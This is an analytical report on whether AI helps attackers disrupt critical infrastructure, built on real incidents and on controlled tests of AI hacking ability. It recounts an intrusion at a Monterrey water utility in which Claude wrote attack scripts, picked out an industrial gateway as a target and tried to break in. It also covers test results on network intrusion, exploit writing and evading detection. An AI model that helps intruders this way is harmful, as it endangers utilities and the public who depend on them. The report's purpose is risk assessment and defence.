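Two of the earlier cases show how a diagram can make infrastructure look safer or more vulnerable than it is. A diagram of Interac's connections would have shown redundant circuits, so an attacker might have wrongly dismissed the company as well protected. A diagram of Italy's grid in 2003 would have shown that its control centre relied on telecommunications, which relied on electricity. An attacker might have expected the control centre to lose contact with the grid as soon as the power failed, but it did not lose contact for about three hours.

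A list with many errors could still help an attacker, depending on how many false alarms it contains. Suppose that a region has 1,000 plausible dependencies, of which 20 would cause serious harm if they failed. An attacker who picks one at random has a 2% chance of choosing a serious one. Now suppose that an AI model flags 18 of the 20, but also flags some of the 980 harmless ones by mistake:

| Harmless dependencies flagged by mistake | Total flagged | Chance that a flagged dependency is serious |
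|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 28 | 65% |
| 10% | 116 | 16% |
| 44% | About 449 | 4% |

These figures are invented except for the 44%, which is how often the timing clue that Sahoo and Acharya rejected gave a positive result in shuffled data. At that rate, the list only doubles the attacker's chance of choosing well, even though it includes nearly all the serious dependencies. At 10%, the chance is almost eight times better than at random, though five out of six choices would still be wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on how much effort each attempt takes. A poor list can still serve an attacker who can hit many targets with little effort, but not one who needs months to enter a single plant.

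Nurjahan and colleagues measured whether the models' answers matched a document, not whether a link would actually fail. To estimate the rate of false alarms in practice, researchers would need to compare a model's predictions with tests of real backups or with records of past failures, as Sahoo and Acharya did for cables.

Attackers have the advantage of choosing targets to suit what they know. They need to find only one serious dependency, while a defender would like to find them all. But defenders can check suspected dependencies much more easily. For example, an operator can switch to its backup supply for an hour and see what stops working. An outsider would usually have to steal the results of such checks or attack the system, and a failed attack could alert the operator to the weakness.

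## Reports of deliberate attacks, without AI and with it

Mapping research shows what an outsider could learn about dependencies, while attack reports show what real attackers learned and where they got stuck. AI had no known influence on the outcome of the attacks on Ukraine's grid, Colonial Pipeline, the satellite company Viasat or Poland's energy sites, so they provide a baseline for judging later attacks.

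### Ukraine: long preparation for short blackouts

On 23 December 2015, attackers inside the computer networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within one to six hours. The North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reported in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) that the attackers had spent at least six months inside the networks. Both organisations considered the attackers' patient study of the networks a greater strength than their tools.

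A year later, an attack on a transmission substation near Kyiv cut power to part of the city for a little over an hour. Joe Slowik of Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had wanted to do much worse by physically damaging the grid's equipment, but that this part of the attack failed.

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) examines five disruptive operations against Ukraine, including these two. Maschmeyer, a political scientist, counts more than a year and a half of preparation for the first blackout and about two and a half years for the second. He attributes this to a trade-off covert attackers face between speed, intensity and control. They work inside systems that belong to someone else and must avoid discovery until they strike. Hurrying leaves them less time to learn the system, which makes the effect weaker or harder to direct. A more intense effect takes longer to prepare,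 and more can go wrong. NotPetya, the self-spreading program of 2017, was intense but out of control. It did billions of dollars of damage and reached companies around the world, some of them Russian.

The preparation times probably overstate the work involved. They start at the first sign of the intruders, who may have spent months spying or waiting for orders. Their superiors may also have wanted only a short blackout. But if most of the time went into learning how the systems worked, AI could help attackers a great deal by shortening that stage. On Maschmeyer's account, a short intrusion that ends in severe and well-directed damage would be the sign of a real change.

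In both blackouts, the attackers directly targeted the companies that supply homes with electricity. That dependency is well known, so the attackers did not need to find a hidden one.

### Colonial Pipeline and Viasat: effects beyond the target

Colonial Pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it found ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, on its business computers. The criminals had got in about a week earlier. They had not touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down because it feared the infection would spread, and restarted it on 12 May. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and filling stations across the south-east ran out of fuel.

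DarkSide, the group responsible, announced that it wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society. This is plausible because the disruption hurt the group's business, though criminals have reason to say it even if it is false. Within about a week DarkSide said it was closing down, and the US Department of Justice later recovered about half of the $4.4 million ransom.

The East Coast's reliance on Colonial was well known, but an outsider could hardly have predicted that the company would shut down a pipeline that still worked. The link between the attack and the shutdown was internal to Colonial and depended on a human decision, so a map of how infrastructures depend on each other would not have shown it. Better knowledge of dependencies would mainly have given DarkSide a reason to choose a different victim.

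The attack on Viasat came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It disabled satellite modems belonging to several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The British government said the main target was the Ukrainian military, which used the service. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity.

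These attackers did use a cross-system dependency on purpose, the Ukrainian forces' reliance on a commercial satellite company. That reliance was not hard to find, and people still dispute how much losing the service hurt forces that had other means of communication. The effect on the German turbines seems to have been incidental. The attackers who hit Dyn also meant to use one dependency and disrupted many others incidentally.

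### Poland: good targets and little effect

On 29 December 2025, during a period of frost and snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

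At the wind and solar sites, the attackers damaged equipment that the grid operator uses for remote monitoring and control, but the sites kept generating power. At the heat plant, the attackers had spent a long time inside the network and stolen sensitive operational information. When they tried to destroy the plant's data, its security software stopped them, and customers kept their heating.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. This one had a physical effect, stopping a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment, which interrupted combined heat and electricity production. The operators reacted quickly, the interruption was short, and customers again kept their heating. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the attackers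 had done it.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blames a group that others have linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Many people depend on heat in a Polish winter, so it was a well-chosen target if the attackers wanted to hurt people. Their difficulty came later, in turning access into a disruption that customers would notice. The wind and solar sites also kept running when they lost contact with their controllers, as equipment does in the safer versions of Korkali and colleagues' grid model. An attacker who relied on that dependency to stop generation would have failed.

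| Attack | Known preparation | Direct effect | Wider effect | Did the attackers aim for the wider effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months inside the networks | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | The usual consequences of a power cut | Probably |
| Ukraine, 2016 | About two and a half years, by Maschmeyer's count | Part of Kyiv without power for just over an hour | The usual consequences of a power cut | Probably |
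| Colonial, 2021 | About a week | Locked business computers | Fuel shortages across several states | No, according to the attackers |
| Viasat, 2022 | Not public | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | 5,800 German turbines out of remote contact | Apparently not |
| Poland, 2025 | "Long-term" at the larger heat plant | Damaged controllers and a stopped turbine | None that customers noticed | Yes, but it failed |

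Colonial took the least preparation and probably disrupted more people's lives than any of the other attacks. This supports the idea that the target can matter more than the attacker's effort. But Colonial's attackers did not want that disruption, and those who spent months or years trying to cut off electricity or heat achieved much less.

### What separates a nuisance from damage

The better-known attacks are unusual. Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, covers a more ordinary sample in *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), its review of published research. The review includes roughly forty incidents, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. Most were espionage or extortion. The team calls many of the recent attempts to interfere with industrial equipment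 "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

Help Net Security draws a stronger conclusion from the review, which is that the attacker's understanding of the machinery separates the few damaging attacks from the nuisances. Two cases from Israel illustrate this argument for process knowledge.

The first was a food factory. The intruder made its refrigeration system flood the compressors with liquid, which destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, Help Net Security notes, but knowing which command will destroy a compressor requires knowledge of refrigeration engineering. Kaspersky ICS CERT was also struck by how well these attackers understood modern refrigeration and its safety weaknesses. Profero, the company that investigated the damage, attributes the campaign to a group directed by the Iranian state.

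The second was a malicious program aimed at water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace found that an error made the program delete itself before doing anything. The code meant to alter the water treatment did not work either, and support for several kinds of industrial equipment was missing or incomplete.

Knowledge of the industry doesn't account for the whole difference between these two outcomes, although Help Net Security concludes that it does. The water program deleted itself because of a coding mistake that any competent programmer could have found by testing. A lack of process knowledge might explain why the most important function was the least finished, but so might impatience, and Kaspersky ICS CERT blames carelessness and immaturity. Separating coding mistakes from gaps in industry knowledge matters for AI because language models were already good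 at finding mistakes in code when their grasp of industrial plants was untested.

The review also describes a program from 2005 that secretly distorted the results of engineering software, without touching any machinery. It did so only in certain simulations of explosions, including some relevant to nuclear weapons. This case is harder to explain without process knowledge, because few programmers would have known which calculations to distort.

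Other figures suggest that attackers look at industrial equipment far more often than they interfere with it. Help Net Security reports that the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices in 70 countries between September and November 2025. The attempts to change data all came from one machine. Some of those who only read data may have been researchers, and others may have been saving what they learned for later, so the difference does not prove that they lacked the knowledge to interfere.

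A second review, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), covers 163 incidents that the victims themselves confirmed. It picks out a handful of attacks on control systems, some of which took place in 2025:

| Target | Effect |
|---|---|
| Water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota | Staff worked by hand for about 16 hours; the plant kept running |
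| High-speed railway in Taiwan | A student's false alarm delayed four trains by 48 minutes |
| Fuel tanks at US filling stations | Displays showed the wrong fuel levels; no physical damage |
| Waterworks in five Polish towns | Attackers changed equipment settings, which put the supply at risk |
| Thermal power plant in Sweden | None, because the plant's protection held |

These cases fit the process-knowledge argument fairly well, since the attackers mostly got into a system and then did little with it. The same review also includes a cyber incident that ruptured a main water pipe in Køge, Denmark. Kaspersky ICS CERT cites it as an example of how small utilities suffer from tight security budgets and does not mention unusual skill. Breaking a pipe may take less engineering than destroying a refrigeration plant. If so, process knowledge is a weaker barrier at simple installations, which include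 many waterworks.

Both of Kaspersky's samples include only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. They may therefore miss a subtle attacker who understood a plant well, because that attacker would be the most likely to pass off the damage as a breakdown.

Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI to soon supply the knowledge that today's attackers lack. It reasons that industrial companies now bring their engineering problems to public AI models, which accumulate knowledge that attackers will one day exploit. The models learn from these conversations only if their developers train on them, and standard business contracts often forbid that. The conclusion may still hold, because models also learn from textbooks and manuals, which RAND researchers identified in 2004 as a likelier source of information for attackers than government maps.

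### The Monterrey water utility

Kaspersky's concern about AI rests largely on one case. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Help Net Security reports that nine organisations were breached, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports 11, plus a water utility. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to study the part about the utility, which provides water and drainage in the Monterrey area.

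Dragos examined more than 350 artifacts, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. According to its May 2026 report, *AI in the Breach*, the intruder had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion, write the software for it and revise that software whenever something failed. The intruder had OpenAI's GPT models analyse the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish.

The intruder entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude gather information about it. Nothing suggests that the intruder was interested in OT or knew much about it. Claude nevertheless picked out a server that passed data between the office network and the systems that monitor and control the waterworks. It identified the server as a gateway to industrial equipment and rated it a valuable target because of the utility's importance to the public. Claude did all this within hours of the intruder gaining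 access.

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude then recommended the gateway as a priority target and made two rounds of attempts to get in. Both failed, and the intruder went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached any controls or even seen how the waterworks was running.

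The case is valuable evidence because investigators can rarely tell how an attacker chose a target. The intruder left so much of the work to AI that the recovered material showed where the idea came from. If more attackers work this way and investigators can obtain similar records, they may find it easier to tell whether anyone is looking for cross-system dependencies.

### Did AI supply direction or only speed?

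One reading of Monterrey is that AI gave the intruder a direction they lacked. Dragos says the model provided the industrial context "autonomously", and that commercial AI tools have made OT more visible to intruders already inside an office network. Help Net Security calls the attack itself worthless but thinks the model's pointing out the gateway had value. In its view, a model that can do this supplies an ingredient whose scarcity has kept damaging attacks rare.

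Dragos also supports the other reading, that AI only did familiar things faster. The techniques were already public, and the AI models added no new way of attacking industrial systems. The time needed to write and adapt the software fell from days or weeks to hours, but the intruder achieved nothing against OT.

How much AI helped depends on whether the same intruder would have noticed the gateway without it in a realistic campaign. They could have looked up the product's name with a search engine, but only if something had made them curious about that server, and a thief looking for data had little reason to be. So AI probably helped direct the intruder, and it may have drawn their attention to a target they would otherwise have passed over.

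That is a much smaller contribution than process knowledge, though, and Help Net Security conflates the two. Recognising a product as an industrial gateway shows an attacker where the controls are but not what to do with them, which the attackers at the Israeli food factory knew. The attempt to enter failed, so we don't know whether Claude could also have helped with using the controls.

Even a little guidance from AI could matter across many intrusions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 data thieves a year get into the office networks of utilities. If 1% of them notice the industrial systems and try to enter, and 2% of those attempts succeed, there is one successful entry every five years. If AI points out the gateway to those systems and 30% try, there are six a year. AI would then have multiplied successful entries by 30 just by giving thieves the idea, without improving their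 techniques. But most of the six would still not know how to cause damage, and some would not want to.

The failure at the gateway is weak evidence about what AI can do now. It was one attempt, against a utility that had taken sensible precautions, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. Help Net Security identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Dragos based its opinion that AI adds no new capability against OT on the attacks it had seen by May 2026. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice to buy more monitoring deserves some caution, but its view that others have exaggerated the threat from autonomous AI runs against its commercial interest.

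The case offers almost no evidence about hidden dependencies. The gateway was an internal pathway between the utility's office network and its control systems. The intruder did not know about it at first, but the utility had installed it and knew what it was for. Claude judged the target important because it belonged to a water utility, which did not require mapping any dependencies. It did not work out which hospitals or factories would suffer if the water stopped, or which supplier the waterworks could not do without.

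### The attacks of mid-2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted water systems in Minnesota. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported that the attack affected technology at more than 30 of them. Several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that US intelligence agencies consider Iran the likely culprit. By mid-August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, according to The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*.

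American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* explains that the attackers ignored the utilities' office computers and directly attacked the small computers that control pumps and valves. They therefore didn't need an internal pathway like the one at Monterrey. The utilities responded by switching off the control computers and sending people to operate the equipment by hand.

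The attacks did little harm. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Crews took the plant offline, and the town asked residents to save water while it drew on a local storage tank (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). Sabin reports that the attacks changed the water pressure in some other towns, where officials told people to boil their water as a precaution. Backup supplies and manual work seem to have stopped the failures from spreading. The attacks were alarming mainly because so many happened at once.

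The official accounts do not establish that AI played any part in the water attacks. Numbers like these could reflect either AI speeding attackers up or a state using a good list of unprotected controllers and some ordinary automation.

In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts for use against a widespread family of programmable logic controllers, the computers that run industrial machinery. The agencies consider the activity reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The attackers work from public information and known flaws. Sabin notes that this kind of device has played a key role in the attacks on water systems, but the agencies did not say that the two sets of activity belong to one campaign.

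A British case is less certain still. Sabin cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iranian-backed hackers broke into a power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the country's electricity supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks has medium confidence that the same hackers were behind the American incidents. He also says nobody outside the investigation knows what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached.

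| Case in 2026 | AI's role, according to those who investigated | Effect on physical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | Wrote the software and pointed out the gateway | None |
| US industrial controllers | Writes scripts for known flaws | None reported; the agencies describe preparation |
| US water systems | Not established | Stopped pumps and altered pressure in some towns |
| British power plant | Not stated | Four-day shutdown |

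In the first two cases, investigators have established that attackers used AI but have reported no physical effect. The other two had clear physical effects, but AI's role in them is uncertain. So far, these reports contain no confirmed example of AI helping an attacker disrupt a physical service.

They also give no sign that attackers are choosing targets for the harm that would spread from them. The five agencies say the attackers search the internet for publicly reachable controllers with outdated software or poor protection, which means choosing targets by how easy they are to attack. The agencies list cascading effects on other systems among the possible consequences of a successful attack, as does NSA (2026), more cautiously, in its press release, but neither says the attackers choose targets to cause such effects.

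The agencies warn that owners may not realise their controllers are reachable from the internet, because an outside contractor set up the connection. Attackers in this campaign could therefore exploit a weakness that operators did not know about. The connection gives attackers a way in, but it is not a dependency, because the plant would usually run well without it. Attackers also do not need AI to find it, since existing search services already list such devices.

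The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that attackers need to write working scripts for industrial equipment. Brian Proctor, who runs the security company Frenos, told The Record that the barrier used to be expertise and is now time. He added that the reconnaissance is the first half of a disruptive attack and that the second half takes little effort once the first is done.

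If Proctor is right, his view would undermine the process-knowledge argument, which holds that most attackers fail at the second half. The agencies' finding that the attackers are reading data from the controllers to understand the plants gives him some support. A controller's program describes how its owner runs the equipment, so an attacker with an AI model to explain it might learn in days what used to take an engineer's experience. But a program written to run a plant safely does not necessarily show what would damage it, and the long record of intruders who reached controls and achieved little is evidence that the second half has been hard until now. The attack reports cannot show how far AI has changed this, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have managed without it.

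## Controlled tests of AI on simulated networks and industrial equipment

Researchers who test AI models have more control than those who investigate real attacks, because they decide what a model starts with and can repeat a test under the same conditions. Much of this testing takes place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence.

The abilities a test measures depend on what researchers give the model at the start. A test cannot measure whether a model can choose targets if the researchers supply a list of them, or whether it can break into a network if it starts inside one. Two tests with the same success rate can therefore support quite different claims about how AI helps attackers.

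### An office network in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's office network. The model starts with access to the network and standard hacking tools, and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database in an attack with 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones and that a run's score depends on how many it reaches. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

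AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten attempts, so the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did much better on AISI's expert-level exercises, which test one skill at a time, succeeding 73% of the time.

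The following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of runs a model finishes. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its runs, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. Some of the apparent improvement may also be luck, because ten attempts is a small sample.

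AISI built a weak path into this range for models to find, so the test measures whether a model can discover and follow an internal pathway in a small, poorly defended network. A skilled intruder could do the same in a few working days, so AI would mainly make that person faster. Someone without the skill might gain a new ability. AISI did not compare how either kind of person performed on the range with and without AI, so its results show what the model can do but not how much it would help an attacker.

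Another AISI measure, the time horizon, comes closer to comparing models with people. It is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. It measures how much work a model can do unaided, not how quickly the model does it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

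AISI timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used estimates for the rest. Each task is self-contained, and the best models now complete nearly all of the longest ones, so the tasks no longer show which of those models is more capable.

### From the office to the controls

AISI's Cooling Tower range includes operational technology (OT) as well as an office network. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office network. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT, since the attempts had not properly tested that ability. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

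In the April test, that version of the model got stuck on ordinary network intrusion, whereas intruders in the real attacks usually reached industrial controls and then did little with them. The May result shows that a model can get past this stage and finish an attack on simulated OT. It is weaker evidence of process knowledge because AISI set the goal, while a real attacker would first have to work out which change to the equipment would cause damage.

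Booz Allen, an American consulting company, tested AI models on physical equipment in an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved equipment within minutes. Starting from a break-in at the network's outer edge, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

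This is good evidence that AI can find internal pathways very quickly. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had spent at least six months inside the networks, though they also had to stay hidden. The Booz Allen result is weaker evidence that AI can cause damage, because moving a machine takes less knowledge of the industrial process than wrecking it. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from results that worry industrial companies.

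### Routes that nobody had planted

A model that finds a planted weakness has found something its testers already knew about. AISI's next range, Zero Energy, removed this limitation. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find and use a route through a security-reviewed company network where nobody has deliberately left one. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with power stations.

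AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
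| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra also solved it, in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. An attacker who moved through these models in order would have gained hacking ability first and then speed, so a claim that AI helps mainly in one of these ways may hold for one generation of models but not the next.

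SpecterOps helped to build the Zero Energy network and the National Cyber Security Centre examined its design, yet the models found ways through it that they were not meant to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says nobody had intentionally placed them there. This is the best evidence so far that AI can discover what a system's owners have missed, as well as piece together what insiders know.

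AISI got similar results on a real system. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to search a staging copy of the institute's own research platform for faulty settings. AISI reports that they found several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one in its cloud environment that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Unlike an outside attacker, the staff had inside access and could check each finding.

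In both cases, however, the models were looking for weaknesses inside one organisation, not for cross-system dependencies.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which would normally make them refuse some requests, so members of the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's perfect score may therefore overstate how well it would have done against the network that AISI meant to build.

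Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, measures more directly how sophisticated a model's exploits are. In its FrontierCyber test, a model must find and exploit flaws in current off-the-shelf systems, with no planted bugs, public write-ups or prepared routes, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but that this did not extend to fully hardened ones.

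That limit is compatible with the same model's success on Zero Energy, which followed many recommended security practices. A company network consists of many products, accounts and settings, and an intruder needs only one weak combination of them, so it offers far more openings than a single hardened product. Most utilities resemble the company network more than the hardened product.

### Attacking when nobody is watching

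Neither Zero Energy nor AISI's earlier ranges had a security team trying to stop the model. The ranges AISI used in April also lacked defensive software that real companies often have, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI's ranges did not test evading detection, and this omission matters because models seem to have improved much less at hiding than at breaking in. Irregular scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 51% on evading detection and GPT-6 Astra at 52%. On finding and exploiting flaws, Sol scored 85% and Astra, the newer model, scored 100%. Astra also succeeded completely on Zero Energy, where Sol had failed completely.

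A watchful defender can keep an intrusion from becoming a disaster. At the larger Polish heat plant, security software stopped the attackers at the last stage. A model that moves quickly and noisily might have set off an alarm earlier or finished before anybody could react. Tests on the ranges cannot show which would have happened.

Paul Shaver, who heads industrial security at Armadin, told Sabin that AI agents can explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. Exploration may go unnoticed because it can look like normal traffic, but the commands that follow may be more likely to set off alerts. Many small waterworks have nobody monitoring their networks, so an undefended test network may be fairly realistic for them.

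### Plans for attacks on industrial systems

In October 2026, the industrial security company Frenos published tests of ten AI models, which it did not name. The models received information about potential targets, such as software that monitors water treatment, and had to put together the steps that would achieve a given objective. The research included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Sabin reports how often the models produced one:

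| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| The best three of the ten | Roughly 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Attackers who could obtain only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have succeeded much less often than with the best three models. But one of the open-weight models beat three that Frenos regarded as more advanced, so general ability does not explain the whole pattern. Some models may have refused to plan an attack, which would lower their scores even if they had the knowledge to do so.

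Frenos supplied information about the targets, so its test hardly measures the discovery of targets, ways in or dependencies. It measures how well a model can turn facts about an industrial system into a sequence of steps, which probably draws on process knowledge. A success rate near 90% would be an important result if the plans were sound. But a convincing plan can still fail at the plant because the equipment has a safety device that the documents omit or because staff notice and switch to manual control.

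Frenos sells security for industrial networks, and other researchers cannot repeat its test on models it has not named. The figures might also be too low. Co-founder Harry Thomas said the software that guided the models was fairly simple and that a better version could have given them more context and feedback.

### Adapting an exploit for a controller

The security company Forescout tested whether AI could help with the exploit itself. Its researchers had already written a working exploit for one industrial controller, and they used Claude to adapt it to a similar controller. This took 8 hours 32 minutes and about $536 in fees, and the researchers needed significant expertise to get past dead ends and false leads, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

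Paganini (2026) explains in *$536 and 8 Hours* that the task was hard because neither Claude nor the researchers had the controller's source code or the usual tool for watching a program as it runs. In other respects it was easier than a real attack, because the flaw was known, a working exploit already existed for a closely related device, and experts were there to correct mistakes.

Forescout's researchers might well have adapted the exploit without AI. If so, Claude saved them time, but nobody measured how much. A beginner using the same model might have got nowhere without the expertise the researchers used to guide the work. The people most likely to benefit are those in between, who can recognise a dead end but lack the patience or specialised knowledge to do everything themselves.

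Cost is a minor obstacle even at this price, and the scarce resource in Forescout's test was expert attention. The adaptation cost about three times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through all of Zero Energy, though this comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and very different tasks.

After the exploit worked, another piece of AI-generated code accidentally destroyed the controller. The accident shows that an attacker who uses AI may do more harm than planned, and that destroying a device can take less understanding than controlling it. It does not show that AI can supply process knowledge, because the effect of losing a controller depends on the plant's design. The Polish wind and solar sites, for example, kept generating power.

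Such unpredictable results would be a serious problem for an attacker who wants a particular effect, though one who only wants disruption might accept them. Maschmeyer described this trade-off between intensity and control in operations against Ukraine.

### Three hours instead of several weeks

The clearest evidence for speed comes from a test meant to help defenders. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, operates a realistic model of a water treatment plant for CISA. Security teams use such models to imitate known attackers or attacks, improve their defences, then repeat the attack to see whether the changes worked.

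In summer 2025, PNNL researchers built a system that let Claude Sonnet 4 turn plain-English instructions into a series of actions against the model plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports their estimate that the system reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of "multiple weeks". If that means two or three 40-hour weeks, AI did the task roughly 27 to 40 times faster.

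This test comes closer to measuring uplift than most of the others, because it compares the same work with and without AI. But the laboratory estimated the figure for people rather than giving a second team the same job. The researchers had also written some of the tools in advance. An attacker planning a single operation would have to count all of that effort toward it, whereas a laboratory that regularly repeats attacks can spread the effort over many exercises.

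The aim of PNNL's test was to imitate an attack, so the assignment included much of the knowledge about what to do to the plant. The test therefore doesn't show that the model understood water treatment. The saving would help an attacker who already had a suitable plan and wanted to test it on a copy of the target.

Claude Sonnet 4 is also more than a year old, and the results on AISI's ranges suggest that today's models would do considerably better. A newer model might need fewer ready-made tools, so less capable groups could also benefit from the saving.

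### What each test measures

The tests differ most in how much of the attacker's work the researchers did beforehand.

| Test | What the model starts with | What it has to find | What counts as success | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Access to a weakly defended office network | A planted route of 32 steps | Milestones on the way to a protected database | Following internal pathways |
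| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Access to an undefended network that includes OT | A way through the office part and the OT part | Completing the range | Internal pathways, and some ability to attack OT |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | A more secure office network, with an accidental head start | A route that nobody planted | Compromising the network | Exploit sophistication and unknown internal pathways |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | A current off-the-shelf system | A flaw with no public write-up | Exploiting the flaw | Exploit sophistication |
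| Booz Allen | An isolated OT laboratory | A way to the controls | Objectives in eight scenarios | Internal pathways and speed |
| Frenos | Information about targets, and an objective | The steps of an attack | A complete plan | Planning, with some process knowledge |
| Forescout | A working exploit for a similar controller, and expert help | The changes that the second controller needs | A working exploit | Help with exploits |
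| PNNL | Ready-made tools and an attack to imitate | How to reproduce the attack | Reproducing it on a model plant | Speed |

None of these tests measures whether a model can find dependencies between systems. Each takes place inside a single network, device or plant, and success means getting data, gaining control or producing a plan. Nobody scored the effects on neighbouring services. For example, predicting which hospitals would lose water after an attack on a pumping station would not improve a model's score on any of the tests.

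In the formula for expected harm, *N × P × C*, the tests provide evidence about the number of attacks people could attempt (*N*) and the chance that each succeeds (*P*). They don't measure the harm that would spread from a success (*C*), which is where knowledge of dependencies would matter most. Their impressive results therefore strengthen the case for exploits and speed without weakening the case for dependencies, and a fair comparison would require testing both.

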